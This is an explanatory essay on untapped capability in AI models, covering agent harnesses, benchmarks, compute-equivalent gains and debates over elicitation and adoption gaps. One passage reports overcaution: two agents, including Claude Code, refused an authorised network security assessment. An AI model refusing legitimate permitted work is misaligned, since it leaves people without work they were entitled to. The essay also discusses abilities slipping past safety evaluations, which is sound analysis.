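# Untapped capability in existing AI models: tools, harnesses and integration into work

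## What surrounds a language model when it works as an agent?

Untapped capability is work that existing artificial intelligence (AI) models could do but do not yet do for anyone. Large language models, the networks behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, take in text and produce more text. On their own they cannot open a file, look up a price or run a program. Developers add those abilities by surrounding the model with ordinary software called a harness (older papers call it a "scaffold"). An agent is a model that runs inside a harness and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Many people who expect AI to change the economy soon argue that harnesses, and the ways firms use them, lag far behind the models, so large gains are possible without training a better model. Others reply that such gains are small or brittle, or that the next model will make them redundant.

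### Base model and post-training

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of making a model. Developers feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

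Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code runs. This training has produced reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models larger.

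Post-training changes a model's weights and a harness does not, which complicates the argument about untapped capability. The claim that large gains need no better base model still allows for post-training, so it is weaker than the claim that they need no further training at all. People who make the argument do not always say which they mean.

After both stages, the model still only turns text into text. Software splits the input into tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words), the model generates new tokens, and the software turns those back into text. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so anything that should influence the next output has to be in the context, which is all the text available to the model at that moment.

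### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents run on much the same plan:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tool definitions, some facts about the computer and the user's request. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, and its definition gives a name, a description and the blanks to fill in. Codex's command-line tool, for instance, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.
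2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The output is either a message for the user or a tool call, meaning text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the blanks.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now has the result in its context when it produces the next output.
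5. The loop stops when an output contains no tool call. The harness shows that output to the user.

The model never runs anything itself. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, point out that a tool call is only a proposal, and that reliability depends on whether the harness checks, runs, refuses or repairs it.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is right. Developers can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but both caps are off by default for those building on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to the manual page *How the agent loop works*. A cap stops the run without showing whether the job is done. To find that out, the agent needs something to test its work against, and Anthropic advises users to supply a check that the agent can run until it passes.

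### A date error, step by step

Suppose a firm's new billing program makes each invoice due one month after its date. The programmer wrote the rule as "same day, month number plus one", so for an invoice dated 31 January the program computes a due date of 31 February and crashes. The user asks an agent to find and fix the error.

The case is invented, but the token counts in the table follow those in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, which simulates a bug fix. In that simulation, 7,850 tokens of instructions and notes load before the user types anything, and the user's request takes 45 tokens.

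| Step | Output of the model | What the harness does and adds to the context | Tokens in context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | Loads instructions, tool definitions, project notes and the request | 7,900 |
| 1 | Call: run the program on an invoice dated 31 January | Runs it; adds the error message, with the number of the faulty line | 8,200 |
| 2 | Call: read the billing file | Adds the whole file | 10,600 |
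| 3 | Calls: cap the due date at the last day of the next month; write a test for the last day of every month | Makes both edits; adds a record of them | 11,600 |
| 4 | Call: run the tests | Adds the results: eleven pass, and 31 December fails because there is no month 13 | 12,800 |
| 5 | Call: make December roll over into January of the next year | Makes the edit; adds a record of it | 13,200 |
| 6 | Call: run the tests again | Adds the results: all twelve pass | 14,400 |
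| 7 | A message that explains the repair, with no tool call | Shows the message and stops | 14,800 |

A chat model that answered once and could not run anything might have returned the repair from step 3, and the program would have crashed on every invoice in December. In step 4, with the test result in its context, the same model wrote the correct rule. The example supports the case for untapped capability, but it also fits the case against it, since a stronger model might well have thought of December at step 3 without the test.

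The table also shows that contexts fill up because the harness only adds text. At the end, the context still holds the first error message and the old version of the file, both out of date, and the request itself is 0.3% of the text. Each call sends everything again, so the seven calls together process about 78,700 tokens to change a few lines. In general, if the first prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *k*, then *n* calls process *nP* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains how Codex avoids most of the repeated computation. As long as the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, the computer can reuse its earlier computation. The work of running the model then grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, which is a good reason for a harness to add new text without changing or removing the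 old.

The context window limits how much can be appended. It is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Anthropic's simulation assumes a window of 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic now offers a million on its recent models. At the billing example's rate of roughly 1,000 tokens a step, the smaller window would fill after a little under 200 steps and the larger after about 1,000. Real jobs can fill the window sooner, because large files and wordy test reports take up far more room than those in the example.

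### The parts of a harness

Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six parts, all of which the billing example used:

- The observation interface puts the state of the outside world into a form the model can use, such as an error message with a line number.
- The context manager selects what goes into each prompt, and in what form.
- The control loop runs the steps in order, and handles retries and stopping.
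- The action interface turns tool calls into real operations on files and programs.
- The state store keeps files, plans and logs outside the context, where they outlast it.
- The verification and governance layer covers tests, permissions, spending limits and the undoing of mistakes.

When a model's context window fills up, the harness usually compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. This process is called compaction. The model then loses the exact code it read earlier, and may also lose instructions the user gave early on.

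Memory files are notes that the harness stores outside the context and loads at the start of each session. The user writes some, such as project conventions, and the model writes others. Anthropic's harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's main notes file, whichever comes first, because every line takes up context.

A subagent is a second agent loop that the main agent starts to handle part of a job. It has its own fresh context, and only its final report goes back to the main agent. In Anthropic's simulated session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens.

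Permissions determine which tool calls the harness runs immediately, which it holds for a person's approval, and which it refuses. If a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. Many harnesses also run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the commands can reach.

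### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for what counts as solved. In a typical task for a coding agent, the agent gets a copy of a real software project and a description of a bug to fix. It works until it stops or reaches a limit, and then the testers run tests on the resulting code. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

An agent's benchmark score depends on the model, the harness and the limits on each run, even when a leaderboard lists only the model. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 software repair tasks, and limited each attempt to 250 steps and six hours, with three minutes per command and no network access. On ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs, they cut the usual limit of 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. An agent that needed 400 steps to finish a task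 would score nothing on it.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, although the agent solves a quarter more tasks. The number of tasks in a point depends on the size of the test. Hu and colleagues drew 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro for one of their comparisons, so a point there is three tasks. On GitTaskBench, which has 54 tasks, a single task moves the score by nearly two points. Scores also vary by chance, depending on which tasks are sampled. For an agent that solves about half of 300 tasks, the standard error from sampling is nearly three points.

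### Two different gaps

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in ordinary use and what it could do with the best tools, harness and context. Hu and colleagues give an example from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, another set of repair tasks. The same model's scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 19.4 percentage points, almost as much as the 22.8-point gap between Claude models using the same harness.

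I would not read 19.4 points as the gain waiting for an ordinary user, however.

The figure is measured from the worst entry, and most users already have a better harness than that. Hu and colleagues also did not rerun the published results it is based on. But nobody knows what the best possible harness would score, so the full gap could be wider. Some researchers express gains like these as a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training computation that would produce the same improvement.

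The adoption gap is the difference between what available AI systems can do and what people use them for. For example, the firm with the billing program might already pay for a coding agent while a clerk still corrects the due dates by hand every month. The agent could repair the program in minutes, but nobody has given it access to the code, or the clerk doesn't know that it could help. The firm needs somebody to grant the access and check the repair, rather than a better harness.

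People often treat evidence for the elicitation gap as evidence for the adoption gap, or the reverse. A 19-point spread on a coding benchmark does not show how many firms use coding agents. Low use does not show that the agents would do the work if firms let them, because they may not be good enough. In some simulated settings AI systems diagnose more accurately than physicians, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they lack the reliability and consistency that real clinical use requires. A hospital that does not use such a system is therefore not forgoing a capability it could have had. The two gaps can also move in opposite directions. A better harness narrows the elicitation gap for the people who adopt it and widens the adoption gap at every firm that does not.

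Both gaps matter for forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition depends on AI's effects rather than its test scores or design, so an existing model could in principle meet it if good harnesses drew out enough of its capability and enough firms rebuilt their work around it.

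## What is the argument that existing models hold large untapped capability?

The best-known statement of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected developers to train models with more computing power and more efficient algorithms, and to "unhobble" them by removing obstacles that keep them from using abilities they already have.

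His simplest example comes from mathematics. For years people had language models answer hard problems with the first thing they produced, and a person answering that way would do badly too. Researchers then found that models did much better, with no change to their weights, if the prompt led them to write out their steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

### Aschenbrenner's evidence

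Aschenbrenner lists six past improvements of this kind:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's preferences between answers) made chatbots usable. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, raters liked a small model with this training as much as a model over 100 times larger without it.
- Chain-of-thought prompting helped on maths and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute.
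- A simple harness let GPT-3.5 beat a bare GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.
- Tools let ChatGPT browse the web and run code.
- Context windows grew from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a dictionary and a grammar in its context, Gemini could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers.
- Better post-training raised GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from about 50% to 72%.

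Only chain-of-thought prompting, harnesses and tools leave the model's weights unchanged. Human feedback and better post-training change them, and the million-token window came with a different model from a different company. Half of the list therefore supports the narrower claim that a little more training can greatly improve a model, rather than the broader claim people often draw from it.

Aschenbrenner puts the gains from unhobbling "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as those from compute and from algorithms, though he admits that they are hard to put on one scale. His own figures support only part of this. He estimates that training compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that better algorithms were equivalent to another 10 to 100 times more compute. For unhobbling, he cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI, in which single techniques typically improved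 results as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and tests by the evaluation group METR that also found large gains. A factor of 5 to 30 is close to the figure for algorithms but far below the one for compute. Three separate gains of 15 times would multiply to about 3,400, but only if they all helped on the same tasks and did not overlap. The InstructGPT and chain-of-thought gains can't simply be multiplied, because the first concerns what raters like and the second concerns maths.

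### Onboarding, longer thinking and a computer

For the years after 2024, Aschenbrenner names three changes that would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

One is onboarding. He compares GPT-4 to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. A very long context could hold that material.

Another source of untapped capability is longer thinking. Aschenbrenner counts each token a model writes while working on a problem as one word of a person's inner monologue. He assumes people think at about 100 tokens a minute and work 40 hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week.

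| Tokens the model writes on one problem | Equivalent human working time |
|---|---|
| Hundreds (ChatGPT in 2024) | A few minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week |
| Millions | Several months |

The conversion measures only quantity. A model can make an early mistake and still write a million tokens, and Aschenbrenner says that the models of 2024 did go off course or get stuck after a while. To estimate the benefit of longer thinking if they stayed on course, he uses Andy Jones's experiment on the board game Hex. Jones found that about 16 times more computation during play could replace 10 times more computation in training. If language models followed the same rule, 10,000 times more thinking would match roughly 1,000 times more training, about the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Unlike most office work, however,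 Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let a program find out which moves work.

The remaining change is to let models use a computer as a person does, so that they can join calls, send messages and work in ordinary applications.

Aschenbrenner thinks better software around GPT-4 would not be enough for everything he describes. In a footnote he says long projects "will require a new kind of training", and he thinks a remote colleague would probably need a somewhat better base model, though possibly not a much better one.

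### The 2024 list in late 2026

Aschenbrenner also listed five things that models could not yet do. Two years later, most of them can.

- **Long-term memory.** Memory files are a partial fix, because the weights still don't change as the model works.
- **Using a computer.** Models can now do this. In September 2026 Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, described in his newsletter One Useful Thing how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a trailer for his book. It built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, and for a later version it operated a video generator through his browser.
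- **Thinking before answering.** Reasoning systems do this as a matter of course, because developers trained them to.
- **Working alone for a day or a week.** The first trailer took 45 minutes. Mollick says that some of his other projects would have taken people weeks, but that is an estimate of the human labour saved, and a model may need far less time than that.
- **Fitting the user and the job.** This is possible, but somebody has to set it up. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes a Dutch family doctor, Fleurique Franke, who built custom versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines. They save her an estimated third of her time.

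Aschenbrenner was right about where products were heading. But that doesn't mean GPT-4 already had these abilities, because GPT-4 never acquired them. Newer models did, with more training and better harnesses, and the list doesn't show how much each contributed.

Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, raised this problem in *AI Timelines and National Security*, arguing that access to tools does not teach a model which tool to use or when, or stop it from inventing facts. Chain-of-thought prompting, he argued, helps only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers them correctly. Models have since become better at choosing tools, and GPT-6 Astra used Blender without clear instructions to do so. This is consistent with Kannegieter's point that the judgement had to come from the model, because the improvement came with a better model.

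### From hardware overhang to capability overhang

People now often call untapped capability an "overhang", a word that first referred to computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough machines to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the related case of a new algorithm that suddenly makes much better use of existing machines. Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* extended the word to any period in which people could build transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised that it is possible.

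Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used "overhang" to mean abilities in existing models that nobody has found yet. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do at its release.

In December 2025, Clark argued in *Import AI 438* that today's AI systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear", and that a better harness could bring out more of their abilities. He cited a test in which ten security professionals and several AI agents searched a university network of about 8,000 machines for weaknesses. The researchers had built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent directs any number of subagents. It performed at the level of the professionals, and some versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a person. Clark compared a harness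 to the management structure that makes human staff effective. Three existing agents found no weaknesses, but two of them, including Claude Code, refused the task. Their results don't measure their skill and exaggerate ARTEMIS's advantage, so the comparison with the professionals is better evidence.

OpenAI took up the word "overhang" in January 2026 and used it for the adoption gap rather than the elicitation gap. In OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the overhang is the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* compares what the tools can do with how typical users use them. Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) instead compares people who take advantage of AI with everybody else.

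OpenAI's main measure is the number of reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy, because it compares users with each other and leaves out what the tools could do at their best. The German technology site heise online objected, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as higher productivity, and that OpenAI itself would profit most from heavier use. Both criticisms are fair, and someone who uses few reasoning tokens may just have easy questions. The same report has plainer and more persuasive figures. Of the people who used ChatGPT's business version in a given month, 19% had never tried its data analysis and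 12% had never tried search.

### Geniuses with bad managers

In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) revisit the elicitation gap. They think current models fail at long tasks mainly because people organise the calls to them badly. In most harnesses, a human designer has decided in advance how to divide up one kind of task. These harnesses are narrow, and designers have to keep updating them. Zhang and colleagues want the model to decide how to divide up the task.

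Their favoured design is the recursive language model. Models do worse on texts much longer than those they trained on, so this design keeps each call short. Given a document of a million tokens, for example, the model could write a small program that cuts it into fifty pieces of 20,000 tokens, calls a model on each piece and combines the answers. The main model has to request ordinary subagents one by one, which limits how finely it can divide the work.

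Zhang and colleagues tried the design with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a test that hides eight passages in a million tokens of text. The model solved almost none of the tasks. After they trained it by reinforcement learning on a much easier version, with one passage in 32,000 tokens, it solved all the hard ones. This is impressive for so small a model, but searching a long text is unusually easy to divide into parts, and the model solved almost nothing with the harness until it had learned to use it. The result therefore supports a claim about what post-training can do with little compute. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that models must still learn to divide tasks correctly, but probably need no further pre-training to do so.

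### Mollick's claim about current models

Mollick makes a stronger claim than any of these writers. In his September 2026 post, he calls GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". He also says they can reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance and a good harness.

His evidence comes from his own projects. Besides the trailer, Astra turned Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a playable 3D game. Fable 5.1 reconstructed the library of the novelist Umberto Eco from videos, photographs and catalogues. It placed about 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown.

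The projects are good evidence that few people know what these models can do. Even Mollick had not known that Astra could operate Blender. The projects are weak evidence that the models work reliably, since he picked the examples, and they provide almost no evidence about large sections of the economy. He also stresses that none of the projects happened on its own. He chose them, knew enough to see where the model went wrong, and asked for second versions. If good results depend on a person like that, a firm that subscribes to the models also needs such people.

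### The argument as six premises

Put together, these writers' claims make an argument with six premises:

1. **The ability is latent.** The model already has it, and nobody has drawn it out. Chain-of-thought prompting is good evidence that this happens, because researchers discovered it long after OpenAI had built GPT-3, as Matuschak, in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, points out. OpenAI also learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript.
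2. **Cheap changes release it.** A new harness, better instructions or some post-training costs far less than pre-training a new model.
3. **The gains are general.** The same changes help with many kinds of work, so nobody has to start again for each task.
4. **The gains last.** They add to what the next model can do, and the next model does not simply make them redundant.
5. **Firms will take them up.** Clark notes that this needs a great deal of dull work, such as putting technical documents into a form that models can use.
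6. **The total is large.** It is big enough to change when we should expect transformative AI.

The weak version of the argument, which hardly anyone disputes, is that people can still build many useful products on today's models. For this to be true, the models need some unused ability, and developers need a cheap way to draw it out and customers willing to buy the result. The gains don't have to be general or long-lasting, since a product that pays for itself in a year was worth building even if the next model replaces it.

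The strong version of the argument holds that existing models are enough for AI to become transformative. For that to be true, the gains from tools, harnesses and integration must be general, widely adopted and very large. Whether the gains last matters more to forecasts than to the strong version. If next year's model can do alone what this year's model needs a harness to do, the harness has brought that ability forward by a year.

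Mollick comes closest to the strong version of the argument, that AI could stop improving today and still transform the economy. Aschenbrenner expected new training and probably a better base model, and Zhang and colleagues expect more post-training, so citing either in support of the strong version overstates what they argued.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, defended the idea of an overhang in a LessWrong post, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*. He argues that most of the abilities we now know GPT-3 has were still undiscovered when OpenAI released it. Developers have since been racing to build the next model and have had little time to study the current one, so recent models probably have many undiscovered abilities too. Alfour considers this dangerous because, under many safety plans, developers stop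 or add protections only once tests detect a certain ability, and a model could be well past that point before any test detects it.

The commenters who disagreed were writing in the second half of 2025, when GPT-5 was new. One guessed that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already drawn out much of the capability that was easy to reach. This commenter allowed that models might still underperform on messy work whose results are hard to check, but thought that better elicitation could, at most, make a model roughly as good at that work as it already is at the tasks it trained on. Spending far more computation on each answer might also give existing models abilities that would otherwise be 6 to 12 months away, but at an impractical cost.

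Another commenter pointed to coding, where Claude 4 Opus solved 67% of the SWE-bench repair tasks with only a command-line tool and 74% with a better harness. That 7-point gap is much smaller than the 19.4-point spread between harnesses that Hu and colleagues found, so part of their spread may come from harnesses that do worse than a command-line tool alone. The commenter also thought that waiting six months for a better model might well help more than using the best harness available three years later.

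Another objection came from a commenter who had watched models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code. The commenter blamed shallow thinking, which they believed no harness could fix. Detailed instructions for a particular task might help, they said, but then a person has done part of the thinking. When asked which useful tasks current models could do with better elicitation, Alfour listed methods rather than tasks, including better prompts, fine-tuning and sampling. He argued that in three years people would know much better how to use current models, just as they had learned to make better use of earlier models after their release.

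That reply is weak evidence, but the doubters made concessions too. The commenter who cited the coding scores accepted that reasoning models had revealed a real overhang in post-training, but did not know how much of it remained. Another participant attributed the mistakes Claude made while running a small shop for Anthropic to a lack of effort by developers, who spend far more on coding agents than on shopkeeping ones. Somebody else answered that models may just be worse at such work. Commenters also disagreed over whether post-training is cheap, as premise 2 requires. One said that xAI used about as much computation for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training it.

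The doubters' arguments apply only to the elicitation gap, not to the adoption gap. The most useful contribution on elicitation was a question to Alfour about whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's if people got the most out of them. Researchers can test this by putting an old model in a new harness and comparing it with a new model on the same tasks.

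## How can gains from tools and harnesses be compared with gains from training?

Ten points gained on a coding benchmark and ten points gained on a history quiz are not the same improvement, because points are easier to win on some tests than on others. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. Theirs is the survey behind Aschenbrenner's figure of 5 to 30 times. For each enhancement, they asked how much more compute a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and define it in four steps:

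1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute *C*, and measure its score, *p*.
2. Add the enhancement to a model with the same training compute, and measure the new score, *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

If a search engine raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would take five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

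Step 3 is the difficult one, because researchers don't train large models just for a survey. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. This usually gives only a lower bound, because the larger model fell short of *p\** and so the true *C′* must exceed its training compute.

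### Toolformer against GPT-3

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. Researchers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this estimate, fine-tuning Toolformer on about 262 million tokens took roughly 10¹⁹ operations. Pre-training the underlying model, GPT-J, took 1.5 × 10²² operations, so the tool training added about 0.1% to the compute.

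Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 times as many as training Toolformer. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so its compute-equivalent gain on those tests is above 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model trained with about 7 times as much compute. On translation it did not improve significantly, even though it could call a translation tool. The gain from the same set of tools therefore ranges from 1 (no gain) to over 20, depending on the task.

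Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. Different developers trained GPT-3 and GPT-J on different data, which may account for some of the difference.

### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues use the term "post-training enhancement" for everything in their survey, including harnesses, prompts and further training. They sort these enhancements into five kinds, and the table gives one example of each.

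| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each use, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on several benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Harness | LATS, an agent that searches for solutions | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |
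| Choosing among solutions | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

LATS explains the factor of 80. For each programming problem, the method searches up to eight levels deep and tries five candidates at each level. It calls the model twice per candidate, once to write it and once to reflect on it, for a total of up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls instead of one. GPT-3.5 with this harness outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, and outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's.

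The compute-equivalent gain doesn't count those 80 calls. A larger model also costs more to run, but the difference is much smaller. If developers increase the model's size and its training text in proportion, ten times the training compute gives a model about three times as big and about three times as expensive per token. LATS makes sense for someone with a few hard problems and no access to the larger model, but a firm with a million routine problems would do better to pay for the larger model.

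### Where the measure breaks down

Some of the survey's figures come from a fitted curve instead of a direct comparison, and these can be very unstable. One study improved a verifier by having people mark each step of a solution, which raised the score on a maths test by 8 points. Without this improvement, a model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller model. If the score rises by the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the bigger model had scored only 5 points higher, the same 8-point improvement would have a gain of 200^(8/5), or about 4,800. A huge figure may therefore just mean that extra training does little for that test. This method gave a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting, and Davidson and colleagues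 themselves found some of these estimates implausibly high.

The estimate of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting did not hold up well either. It came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it is, and the prompt look better. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with another family of models and eight other sets of questions, most of them less mathematical. On seven of the eight, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful result.

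For agents, the ratio often can't be calculated. A bare model cannot browse the web or edit a file however much compute went into training it, so *C′* does not exist for those jobs. The joint effect of several enhancements is also unknown. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, but few of the papers they surveyed tested enhancements both separately and together. Each surveyed team also chose its own benchmarks, and had an incentive to pick ones on which its method did well.

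The survey concluded that most of these enhancements beat a fivefold increase in training compute on some benchmark, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the techniques improve systems' "capabilities" about as much as five times the pre-training resources would. That is a stronger claim, because extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic.

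### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that measures gains without converting them into compute. METR gave agents 195 tasks, which included building a small web server, repairing a broken one and answering graduate-level science questions with a browser. It first kept the harness fixed, a simple loop with two tools for running commands and code, and changed only the version of GPT-4. The base model solved 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, solved 30%. METR reports the rise as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded scores, and compares it to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

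METR then kept the June model and improved the harness, adding tools for editing files, browsing and looking at images, and rewriting the prompts. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. This agent solved 38% of the tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the further 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Two public harnesses, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's simple loop with the same model.

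In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cited these results as "very large performance improvements" from unhobbling, with scores rising from 5% for the base model to 20% for GPT-4 at release and nearly 40% by 2024. His numbers are right, but roughly three quarters of the rise came from OpenAI's training, and he lists better post-training among the causes. METR drew almost the opposite lesson, that it is probably hard to raise an agent's ability dramatically once the model has been competently trained for that kind of work.

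METR called this tentative and expected "substantial headroom to remain". Its researchers had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% is probably too low and the gain from post-training too high. They had also dropped some groups of tasks that an agent built on a newer GPT-4 could not do at all, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. On the other hand, they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and they left several obvious techniques untried.

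### Does post-training count?

Aschenbrenner and METR drew such different lessons from one experiment because they asked different questions. If post-training counts as releasing ability that the base model already had, GPT-4 rose from 5% to 38%, and the case for untapped capability looks very strong. The rise was only from 30% to 38% if just outside software counts, and that software included a second model that METR had to train.

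Similarly, only three of the 16 entries in Davidson's survey have an estimated gain and require no training: putting solved examples in the prompt, chain-of-thought prompting, and LATS. All three make the model at least five times as expensive to run.

A newer comparison, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar split. It tested four small open base models on seven benchmarks. The bare models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% with solved examples in the prompt, while their developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The 7.5% partly reflects answers in the wrong format. One model scored 8.5% on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would have given 25%. The most telling result is for function calling (writing a correct tool call), where the base models scored 1.7% with examples in the prompt and the post-trained versions scored 85%. A harness can do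 very little with a model that can't write a tool call, so much of what people credit to harnesses depends on earlier training.

Some of that training may not need a laboratory. In their main experiment, Rank and colleagues had AI agents do the post-training, with ten hours and a single chip for each model and benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, not far above what examples in the prompt had achieved. On function calling alone, though, one agent got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own post-trained version. So a firm with an open model and one narrow job might be able to do its own post-training for very little money. But broad ability took the developers thousands of chip-hours, and outsiders can't access the weights of closed models such as GPT-4.

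Today's AI products already include the jump from 5% to 30%. The untapped part is whatever the next round of post-training would add, which can be a lot. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain for the reasoning systems that followed GPT-4o and for a pair of Claude models. The central estimate is about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. In the Claude pair, roughly half of the gain came from training and half from letting the model think for longer. Epoch's researchers call the estimates highly uncertain, partly because they had to guess which reasoning model was built from which ordinary one. They found the largest gains in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

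Post-training is also no longer a negligible part of training. The survey's figure of under 1% dates from 2023. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI was focusing on scaling up post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5. This weakens the idea that post-training only releases abilities the base model already has. That idea is plausible when a tiny amount of extra training produces an ability, because the base model probably had most of it already. But when post-training is a large part of the total, the model may well have learned the ability at that stage, in which case "untapped" is the wrong word for it.

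### A forecast of the gap, and the outcome

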